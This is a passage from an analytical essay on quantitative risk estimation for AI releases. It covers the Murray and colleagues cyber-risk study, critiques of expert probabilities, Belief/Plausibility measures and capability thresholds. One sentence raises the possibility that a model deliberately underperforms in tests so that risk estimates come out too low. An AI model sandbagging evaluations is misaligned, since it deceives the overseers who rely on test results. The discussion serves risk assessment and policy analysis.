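The authors checked this against what is known about the ransomware trade. Their figures imply that a ten-person group takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. They assume that roughly 3,000 people are in the business, which would put total ransoms at about $600 million a year, against recorded worldwide payments of $813 million in 2024. This is reassuringly close for a calculation built from so many separate guesses. However, the check covers only ransoms. About four fifths of the damage per attack in the scenario is the victim's recovery cost, and that estimate comes mainly from surveys by one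 security company.

With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further in simulations of a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The amateur invoice fraud scenario showed the largest increase at the 2025 level because the simulated experts rated AI as already useful for writing personal emails and researching victims. No single input explained the increases across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

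The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to a fault in the procedure. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even where they expected little real change. Some of the study's smaller effects may therefore come from the shape of the ranges alone.

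The ranges for the ransomware scenario are very wide. With 2025 models, the simulated experts' answers gave an expected loss between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The most common value was about $103 million. For a model that solves every task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The nine human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their results were so skewed that the average lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated totals, which means a few very high estimates largely determined the headline figure.

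Murray and colleagues describe the method as validated through its application to cyber offence. The checks they report are the reviewer who caught the false figures, the comparison between simulated and human experts, and expert review of the scenarios and of how difficult the benchmark tasks are. These checks test whether people agree with each other or with the evidence behind the baseline, but none compares a predicted rise in harm with a rise that occurred. The cyber study calls its results illustrative, warns readers not to treat them as forecasts, and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this time.

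That advice considerably weakens the case for using such figures in release decisions today. The remaining arguments are that numbers are worth having, and some of these arguments don't depend on the current numbers being accurate.

### A decision implies a probability

Supporters can point out that a provider has to decide whether to release a model even if it has no estimate of the risk, and that its decision implies a view of the risk either way. Suppose the provider in the invented ransomware scenario would tolerate at most EUR 250 million of damage a year. If it releases the model, it is acting as though at most 5% of attacks succeed, because 100 attempts with a 5% success rate and EUR 50 million of damage per successful attack would reach that limit. The provider may never have considered this assumption, and if nobody wrote it down, an outsider who believes the true rate is 8% can't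 challenge it.

This argument is persuasive for a provider that weighs expected harm against a limit, but less so for one that follows a rule such as "no release until outside testers fail to break the safeguards". An observer could not infer a specific probability from that rule, and the provider could defend it without having one. The rule still needs some justification, however, and anyone who asks why it is strict enough will soon have to consider how likely harm is once the testers have failed.

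A probability given without reasons, such as "about 2%", is as hard to dispute as a rating of "moderate". Readers can criticize the ransomware baseline because the cyber study gives the sources and reasoning behind each input. For example, Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay a ransom, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back. They prefer the lower figure because the survey seems to ask about each company's worst attack. A reader who disagrees can use 56% instead, which raises the yearly total by only about 18%.

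Other inputs affect the total much more. The table shows the total when one input at a time is set to the low and high ends of the study's range. The starting total is $104 million, rather than the published $102 million, because it uses the unrounded damage per attack.

| Input | Best estimate | Range in the study | Resulting yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ransom paid per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | $90 million to $134 million |
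| Victim's recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $60 million to $213 million |
| Chance of spreading through the network once inside | 65% | 50% to 80% | $80 million to $128 million |

The recovery cost is clearly the best target for a critic with limited time, because the comparison with worldwide ransom payments did not test it. A critic who had only a verbal rating would find it very hard to be this specific. This example is probably the best evidence for the supporters' argument, but it comes from the baseline, where sources exist. The corresponding entry for the effect of AI is an expert's opinion and the reasons for it. A reader can dispute those reasons but has much less to check them against.

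### Comparing AI with aviation

Other industries set numerical limits on risk, and checking whether an AI model would meet such a limit requires a numerical estimate. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation limit described earlier and hope regulators will eventually set limits for AI in terms of expected harm. They think a limit on harm would be easier to agree on than a limit on capability. Most people have a view on how much damage is too much, but very few have a view on what a model should score on Cybench.

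To apply a limit on total risk, the analyst first has to decide how much of that risk a scenario represents. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most $1 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, and analysts judged that ransomware against small companies would make up a tenth of the total. The limit for that scenario would be $100 million. That limit depends on the analysts' estimate of the share, and the method has no procedure for estimating shares that is as developed as the one for the inputs. The paper also acknowledges that it has no figure for total risk. Its nine scenarios had to be very specific before experts could estimate them, and together they cover only part of cybercrime.

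Uncertainty is the larger obstacle. Almost any limit that a regulator might plausibly choose for this scenario falls within the range of $9 million to $1.75 billion. The regulator could compare the average with the limit, but the average depends heavily on the highest estimates. If the regulator instead required the top of the range to fall below the limit, very few models would pass. The choice between these two rules would probably determine more release decisions than the experts' answers would.

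Aviation has a further advantage, as engineers can test components repeatedly and count the flights without failures. Ransomware gangs, unlike aircraft parts, also change their behaviour to evade safeguards. Murray and colleagues reply that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods and that AI has to start somewhere. That is a fair defence of doing the work, but it gives no reason to trust the first results as much as those from methods developed over decades.

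The figures are more useful for choosing between safeguards, as in the invented example, because errors in inputs such as the cost of recovery largely cancel out. The paper recommends using the results for relative comparisons like this, for example to choose which stage of an attack defenders should work on first. Such comparisons would help a provider reduce a risk, but the decision under Measure 4.2 is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on its absolute size.

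### Where the experts part ways

Breaking a scenario into steps should also show which step people disagree about. Two experts who rate the overall risk "high" and "moderate" may not discover that they disagree only about how many new criminals would enter the trade.

The nine human experts in the cyber study disagreed on specific points. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and this difference grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Some thought that AI would bring in many new ransomware gangs. Others replied that technical skill was never the main barrier, since established gangs demand deposits and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that writes excellent code would be good at negotiating a ransom.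 A dispute about whether the risk was "high" would not have raised these questions, which researchers could investigate, for example by interviewing negotiators.

Murray and colleagues point out that experts may have differed less on probabilities than on the number of attackers partly because a probability cannot go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Some experts on their panel also made plain errors. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, as though AI would hinder the attackers, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. The structured format at least makes such errors visible, so an organiser can ask the expert about them.

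Agreement among experts is harder to interpret. The team checked whether experts whose best guess was far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were evidently still very confident in estimates far from the average. A narrow spread of estimates also does not show that a value is correct, because the whole panel may share the same mistake.

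Decomposition also has critics. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the approach on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that it would be better to describe the actual AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly how likely a certain attacker would be to succeed with it. Someone in the same exchange doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The team behind the approach conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and added that experts had sometimes complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. The team is working on other indicators, including more realistic simulated networks and records of incidents.

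The objection seems right for a single important release, when a provider can brief a panel on the model. The benchmark link is useful when models appear every few weeks. Once experts have provided values for each level of capability, an analyst can look up a new model's score and recalculate in an afternoon without reconvening the panel. But this method assumes that a model's score reflects its usefulness to criminals. That assumption becomes weaker the more the model differs from those the experts had in mind.

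### Predictions that can turn out wrong

Finally, numerical predictions can be tested against what happens. A company that predicts a model will cause a tenfold increase in cybercrime damage has to revise its assumptions if damage doesn't change, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a prediction that the model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. Murray and colleagues see such revisions as the way risk estimates would improve over time.

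Their ransomware scenario shows how difficult the check would be. At the baseline, the ten gangs collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. A tenfold increase would add about $190 million, or 23% of the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. That total was about 36% lower than the year before, according to Chainalysis, the company whose data the study uses, so even a tenfold increase in this one scenario would be smaller than that one-year drop. Recovery costs are even harder to track. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that plausible estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime had spanned several orders of magnitude. The paper narrows that range, which should give future comparisons a better baseline, but the remaining uncertainty could still easily hide a rise in one type of attack.

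The predictions are also conditional. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the model's abilities and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. If the expected wave of attacks does not occur, the experts may have overestimated the model, the provider's safeguards may have worked, or companies may have started using AI for defence. Murray and colleagues also face the attribution problem described earlier, because models and crime are changing at the same time.

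They suggest looking for effects closer to the individual steps. One of their ransomware models predicts that the number of attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI models solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. They also want to publish predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance and compare them with the results. Both proposals look practical, and the trials would remove the problem of defenders changing their behaviour. Neither would help much in deciding whether to release the AI model under discussion, because the results would come after the decision. The results would improve later estimates if somebody keeps the records and publishes the failed predictions.

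For the most severe harms, such as an engineered pandemic, even this slow correction is mostly missing.

### What the supporters concede

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the scarcity of harms traceable to AI also makes their models hard to validate against events. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the years without attacks put a loose upper limit on the baseline.

The method probably also understates the worst outcomes. Experts give a range for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to account for a rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual. Murray and colleagues say analysts should model such extremes separately. The calculation also leaves out the extra criminals a higher success rate would attract, which the invented example included.

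Some errors could affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate that starts from its benchmark score will be too low. Murray and colleagues think the probability of such a failure could eventually outweigh every other input. A panel cannot correct for this by answering its questions better, because those questions take the test result as given.

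The method also requires an event that analysts can divide into steps and damage that they can measure. It is not meant to cover bias or risks that build up gradually, such as disruption to the labour market. Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, is included on the ground that it involves an identifiable actor and a sequence of steps. That reasoning fits a campaign to swing a particular election well enough. It fits much less well when many people slowly come to trust a chatbot more than they should, because there is no attacker and no attempt that could succeed or fail.

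## The case against basing policy on expert probabilities

Murray and colleagues expect expert estimates of AI risk to improve as data accumulate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, at least on current evidence, governments should not rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They largely accept that a person can give a probability to a one-off event, but say that nobody can support these particular probabilities well enough to justify imposing burdens on people who disagree with the estimates.

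### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to ask for evidence behind AI forecasts, as they would if a forecaster announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They see only three kinds of answer a forecaster could give a sceptic.

One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difficulty of choosing which events count as similar, known as the reference class problem, as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Comparable events are harder to find for wars and elections, and harder still for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons,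 but none of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether humans would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also use a theory of the system. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. That assumption has much weaker support than those behind the asteroid estimate, and the resulting estimate does not address loss of control.

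Without past cases or a theory, experts can base their probabilities only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these probabilities as guesses, and point out that they differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who spent months trying to persuade one another in a forecasting tournament. They also found that the forecasters' reasons were mostly speculation of the kind that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines, with little use of quantitative models.

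### Why a good track record is weak support

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a forecaster's track record is reason enough to trust her probabilities when she has no argument for them. They say that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophes, just as it would not carry over to alien landings. They add that a track record provides very little evidence of how well someone judges rare events.

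Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Her average score is only slightly worse, because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the average penalty for rounding those up is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

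Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%. That test is far more manageable, but it still needs known outcomes for about a thousand questions about rare events, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Estimates for a single step in an ordinary cyberattack are much easier to check. If experts put the chance of getting into a network at 20%, a few dozen recorded attempts would be a useful check.

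Narayanan and Kapoor also expect extinction forecasts to be too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure is better off choosing the high end of her range. These pressures would not necessarily affect a panel chosen by an AI provider, which has a commercial reason to prefer low figures.

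### The objection from legitimacy

Better forecasting could in principle solve the problem of accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor also object that an official who uses a prediction to restrict what people may do owes them reasons. The official can only get those reasons from the forecaster. By contrast, a person who predicts the winner of a horse race need not explain the prediction, because others can ignore it. Their objection relies on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs that people can reasonably reject.

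Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. This would mainly burden the companies and researchers who benefit from open models. If they ask why they should accept the restriction, "experts think there is a 3% chance of extinction" is a poor answer when the experts can't explain how they arrived at 3%. It would be just as poor if 3% happened to be exactly right, so even much more accurate forecasts wouldn't meet this objection unless the forecasters could also explain their figures.

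Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), this time as a criticism of cost-benefit analysis in general. An analyst who multiplies each outcome's value by its probability also needs to know what each policy would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost by restricting access to AI, or even say whether the restrictions would make a catastrophe more or less likely. It is also unclear how much weight the analyst should give to violating the principle of legitimacy. They report that many scholars who opposed a 2024 California AI safety bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its proper authority.

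Some critics of relying on expert probabilities recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Examples include research on risks, transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these impose modest costs, and a government can defend them without estimating the probability of extinction.

The principle is less neutral than it looks, however, because releasing a model can also impose risks on people for disputed reasons. Patients whose hospital loses its computer systems never agreed with the provider that the risk was small, and they too could reasonably reject that view. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasts are too low. They acknowledge in the later work that people can debate how much justification a government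 owes. Anyone who thinks exposing the public to a danger needs as much justification as restricting a company has reason to examine low estimates as closely as high ones.

### From extinction to a cyberattack on a hospital

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, or to their use by companies and other private decision-makers. They support forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on well-designed tests or effects on the economy, and think that forecasts need less justification when the policy is less burdensome. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that discusses new legal scholarship, reads *AI as Normal Technology* as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and not laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

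Most of the risks covered by the Code lie somewhere between deepfakes and extinction. One example is a criminal group that uses a new AI model to get into a hospital's network and lock its records, so that delayed treatment kills patients. How well Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to it depends on the step:

- **Criminals choose a hospital and get in.** Past attacks on hospitals exist, so there is a comparison group. It is worse than an insurer's, since attackers change their methods and many victims keep quiet.
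- **The attack stops treatment.** Here there is something close to a theory. The hospital's engineers can trace which machines and records depend on the network, and past computer failures show how long recovery takes.
- **The new model makes the attack easier.** No past case involves this model. Evidence about older models helps somewhat, as would trials in which some testers use the model and others do not, but much of the answer is judgement.
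- **Criminals hit many hospitals in the same week.** There may be no close precedent, and a theory would have to predict how criminals and hospitals respond to one another. This comes closest to the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Their objection therefore has little force against the first two steps but a good deal against the later ones. This is a problem for providers, because the later steps matter most in law. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk arguably covers only the risk that advanced models add, and the model adds that risk at the third step.

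Dividing the attack into steps still helps, because it limits how wrong the experts can be. In the invented ransomware scenario, the steps had chances of 20%, 50% and 20%, which gave the attack a 2% chance of success. If experts think the model would raise the first step's chance to somewhere between 30% and 60%, the attack's chance becomes 3% to 6%. Even if the model made the first step certain to succeed, the attack's chance would be only 10%. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that people who don't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out twenty billion and ten thousand, whereas an estimate of the chance of extinction has no such natural limits.

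The limit applies to each step, not to the whole calculation. titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the campaign into six stages and assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the later ones should rise. An 80% chance at each stage would have given 26%. An AI model that gets criminals into a hospital's network may likewise be unusually good at the next steps. The number of attackers also has no ceiling, as the experts in the ransomware study found.

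titotal is also sceptical about the largest attacks, even where records are plentiful. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 terrorist incidents and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks of that size occur. titotal extended their line to the whole human population and got a chance of extinction from terrorism of three in a billion over fifty years. He warns against taking it seriously, because a very slight downward curve in the line would make the result at least 1,000 times smaller. Extending the record of hospital attacks from one hospital to five hundred is a much shorter step, but it has the same weakness.

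*The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on security engineering, makes a more radical objection to using probability for cyberattacks. It argues that the usual definition of risk in safety work, as a combination of probability and severity, does not suit security. The chapter starts from a software flaw that inevitably leads to harm once something triggers it. The remaining uncertainty is largely whether somebody will find the flaw and decide to use it, and a decision is not a random failure like a worn-out part. This is a good reason to distrust failure rates borrowed from engineering, but a weaker reason to distrust probability as a degree of belief, since people can be more or less confident about what others will decide. EU providers must also still consider probability, because the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

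Who uses the figure also matters. Under the Code, the provider makes the estimate and decides on release. This resembles the private use that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but the provider is using the figure to meet a public duty, and other people bear the consequences if it is too low. Their demand for reasons seems to apply here too, and the provider would have to supply them. Their objection would apply directly if the AI Office withdrew a model because its own panel gave a 5% chance of disaster. The AI Office would have a stronger case if it acted because the provider had failed to show that the risk was acceptable, since it would not then need its own probability.

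### Replies from forecasters

The most direct reply to the essay is *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and wrote in a personal capacity. Hickman argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Numbers make disagreements clearer, because people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. They also help people reason about events without a good comparison group, and they put a forecaster's reputation at stake.

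Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether it would happen before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and about 70% by 11 February, while respected publications were still running articles that said Russia would probably not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The case shows how a group can combine conflicting news into a single probability and update it as evidence arrives. But it is one success, and forecasters had troop movements and diplomatic statements to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics but doubt that similar evidence exists for extinction.

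Hickman also describes two people, one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both learn that an AI-assisted cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. The first, who had thought such an attack only 1% likely, raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had expected an attack and barely changes theirs. The first person's estimates are incoherent in the sense defined earlier. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it gives one in 100,000, already ten times the original estimate. The mistake partly supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily careful people go wrong with very small probabilities.

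Hickman's reply says much less about legitimacy. Better communication and a public record of errors would help citizens judge forecasters, but someone who loses access to open models could still fairly ask why a disputed figure should settle the matter. She comes closest to an answer when she asks Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, how large that increase would be. If critics cannot support that claim any better than forecasters can support the 3% figure, then a decision not to restrict AI also relies on a disputed belief. A reader who commented under the essay made the related point that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

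This weakens the claim that restrictions increase the risk, but the principle of legitimacy can hold without that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the government needs a better reason to restrict people than to leave them alone. A critic has to challenge that asymmetry, for example by arguing that exposing people to danger also needs justification, and Hickman does not. Her reply answers part of the point about accuracy but mostly leaves the point about legitimacy unanswered.

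In the 2024 podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, the host of Doom Debates dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them with evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that people can assign such probabilities, so defending Bayesian reasoning does little to show that a government is justified in acting on them.

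### One number can hide how little an expert knows

In May 2026, Lohn made a different criticism, that a single probability hides an expert's ignorance. He represents the state of the evidence by three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the harm will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). He calls C Belief. Plausibility is 1 − N, or whatever the evidence against the harm has not ruled out. The probability is C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

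The table applies these definitions to his two experts who both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%.

| | Expert A: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | Expert B: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (C) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Certainty that it will not happen (N) | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility (1 − N) | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability (C ÷ (C + N)) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two experts can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Expert A has examined every face of a thousand-sided die and found stars on 250 of them, so she is uncertain only about which face will land upward. Expert B has examined four faces and found one star. Both estimate a 25% chance of rolling a star. Examining four more faces could lower B's estimate to 12.5% or raise it to 62.5%, while A has no faces left to examine. A regulator who heard only "25%" from both would not know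 that a little more research could change B's estimate substantially.

B's figure also depends on how the analyst treats what B does not know. Lohn notes that from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance amounts to a starting probability of 50%. If the analyst divided B's ignorance equally between the two outcomes, B's figure would be about 50%, and A's would stay at 25%.

Lohn uses the same arithmetic to show that experts can disagree about less than their probabilities suggest. In one study, a group worried about extinction from AI gave it a 25% probability and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Both groups could assign 0.0005 to the evidence for a catastrophe, with the worried group assigning 0.0015 to the evidence against it and 0.998 to what remains unknown, and the sceptics assigning 0.4995 and 0.5. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains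 unknown. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that they also differed on the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody can tell from the probabilities alone.

Lohn would therefore also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. Their answers give C and N, and the remainder is ignorance. If an expert has already given a genuine probability, one extra question is enough. For example, an expert who states a probability of 25% and a Plausibility of 0.997 must have an N of 0.003 and a C of 0.001. Lohn has not yet seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, so it is unclear whether experts would answer these questions consistently.

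The questions would be especially useful for a scenario with several steps. Suppose experts on the invented ransomware attack give a Belief of 0.2 and a Plausibility of 0.9 that the attackers get in with the new model's help, 0.45 and 0.55 that they gain control, and 0.15 and 0.25 that they lock enough data. If ignorance about one step is unrelated to ignorance about the others, multiplying these figures gives a Belief of about 1.4% and a Plausibility of about 12.4% for the whole attack. With 100 attempts a year and losses of EUR 50 million per success, that is about EUR 68 million to EUR 619 million a year. The first step contributes the most to that gap, because its range changes the result by a factor of 4.5, compared with about 2 for the other two steps together. The provider therefore has good reason to spend its next testing budget on the first step.

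The Princeton critics Narayanan and Kapoor see ignorance as a reason for governments not to impose restrictions, whereas Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy. But a harm that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility close to 1 because no one has gathered evidence against it, so a regulator who acted on Plausibility alone would have to restrict almost anything new. For signatories, the Code settles part of this dispute by requiring a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, so a large ignorance figure should count against release.

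Measure 3.4 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows "other adequate formats" besides those it lists. Lohn's three numbers could probably qualify if the signatory also states how severe the harm would be, because they contain a probability and give the AI Office information that a score of "moderate" leaves out. The clear exception is a claim of total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], which gives no probability because the formula would divide zero by zero. A signatory that reported only this would not have given the estimate of the probability of harm that the measure requires.

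The requirement for state-of-the-art methods is a bigger obstacle. Lohn can cite an established risk-analysis literature on these techniques, but different rules for combining expert judgments give different results, and he concedes that some lead to paradoxes. A signatory that replaced its probabilities with an untested method would be taking a legal risk. It could easily avoid that risk by reporting the probability in one of the listed formats and adding the Belief and Plausibility figures, which would also help it justify the size of its safety margin.

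## The case for letting estimates inform but not decide

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people on the basis of a disputed probability, and SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. A provider could agree with both and still find a use for risk estimates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first state how much risk would be too much, then use that limit to help choose which model capabilities call for safeguards, and decide mainly by testing for those capabilities. Expert probabilities help to write the rule, and test results determine whether a model meets it. Similarly, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires risk tiers based on capabilities and lets a provider add risk estimates to them.

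### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk limit sets the maximum acceptable harm or chance of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability limit is an ability, such as breaking into a company network unaided, that makes a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

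An article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and notes that the definitions of these terms are not universally accepted. Some people count safeguards as part of a capability limit, while others see them as a response to it. The Code's risk tiers are capability limits with safeguards attached.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability limits because risk limits refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. But they think companies can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. An estimate that starts from test results includes any errors in the tests and adds errors about attackers, defenders and damage. Koessler and colleagues would give risk limits a more direct role if estimates became more reliable.

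Companies reached much the same conclusion. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, presents capability limits as a compromise because they are more closely linked to risk than limits on the computing power used in training, and easier to measure than risk itself.

Schuett was later the first author of *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on expert views. It found that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, but that capability limits are also hard to set and apply because current model tests are weak. It also warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a risk limit.

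That warning is a good reason to make the estimate early. A company that estimates risk in the week before a launch knows which answer will delay its product, while one that sets a capability limit a year ahead does not yet know which model the limit will stop. The protection is only partial, because the company can choose a lenient limit or rewrite a strict one.

### From a limit on damage to a limit on ability

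The invented ransomware scenario shows how a provider could turn one kind of limit into the other. As before, the provider tolerates at most EUR 250 million of damage a year, which 100 attempts at EUR 50 million per success would reach with a 5% success rate. Assuming that the model helps only with getting into the network, the provider can divide that 5% by the chances of the two later steps, gaining control (50%) and locking enough data (20%):

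- 5% ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = a 50% chance of getting in

The provider now needs to know which test result corresponds to a 50% chance of getting in. It has to ask experts, because testing the model can't show how well criminals would use it against companies that are trying to stop them. The table shows invented expert answers for models that reliably solve hacking tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human specialist would need.

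| Longest task the model reliably solves | Experts' chance of getting in | Yearly damage, 20 criminal groups | Yearly damage, 30 criminal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 33% | EUR 165 million | EUR 248 million |
| Four hours | 50% | EUR 250 million | EUR 375 million |
| Eight hours | 70% | EUR 350 million | EUR 525 million |

With 20 groups, the capability limit should be set at four-hour tasks. If the model attracts ten more groups, the limit should drop to one-hour tasks, even though the number of new groups has nothing to do with the model's test scores.

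A cautious provider could choose the one-hour limit because damage stays within EUR 250 million under either assumption. This resembles robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks to compare options across many plausible futures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI. The stricter limit would also put safeguards on models that may not need them.

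A real calculation of this kind exists for biological weapons, although it starts from AI capabilities and estimates the risk. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He supposed that future AI systems had passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI help enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts rates "satisfactory".

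Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) then gave a median estimate that the chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

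Expert judgement enters this calculation several times. The trial could measure how many graduates could make the virus, but not how many would want to. Righetti assumed that the share who would try in a given year doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The second test needs a panel of experts to produce a result.

Suppose a regulator set the limit at a 0.5% yearly chance of such an epidemic, and the risk rose in a straight line as the two abilities improved together. The model would reach that limit once it enabled about 4% more graduates to make the virus on Righetti's estimates, or about 8% more on the reviewers' medians. The two sets of estimates are close by the standards of the field, but the second puts the capability limit about twice as high as the first.

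Righetti also valued the 12,000 additional deaths a year he estimated at about $100 billion, which he says is the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or $50 billion at the same value per death.

### How providers word their findings

OpenAI, which has signed the Code, bases its decisions on capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. Models that reach High must have safeguards. Both definitions refer to what a model "could" do, so a model can meet them however unlikely the harm is.

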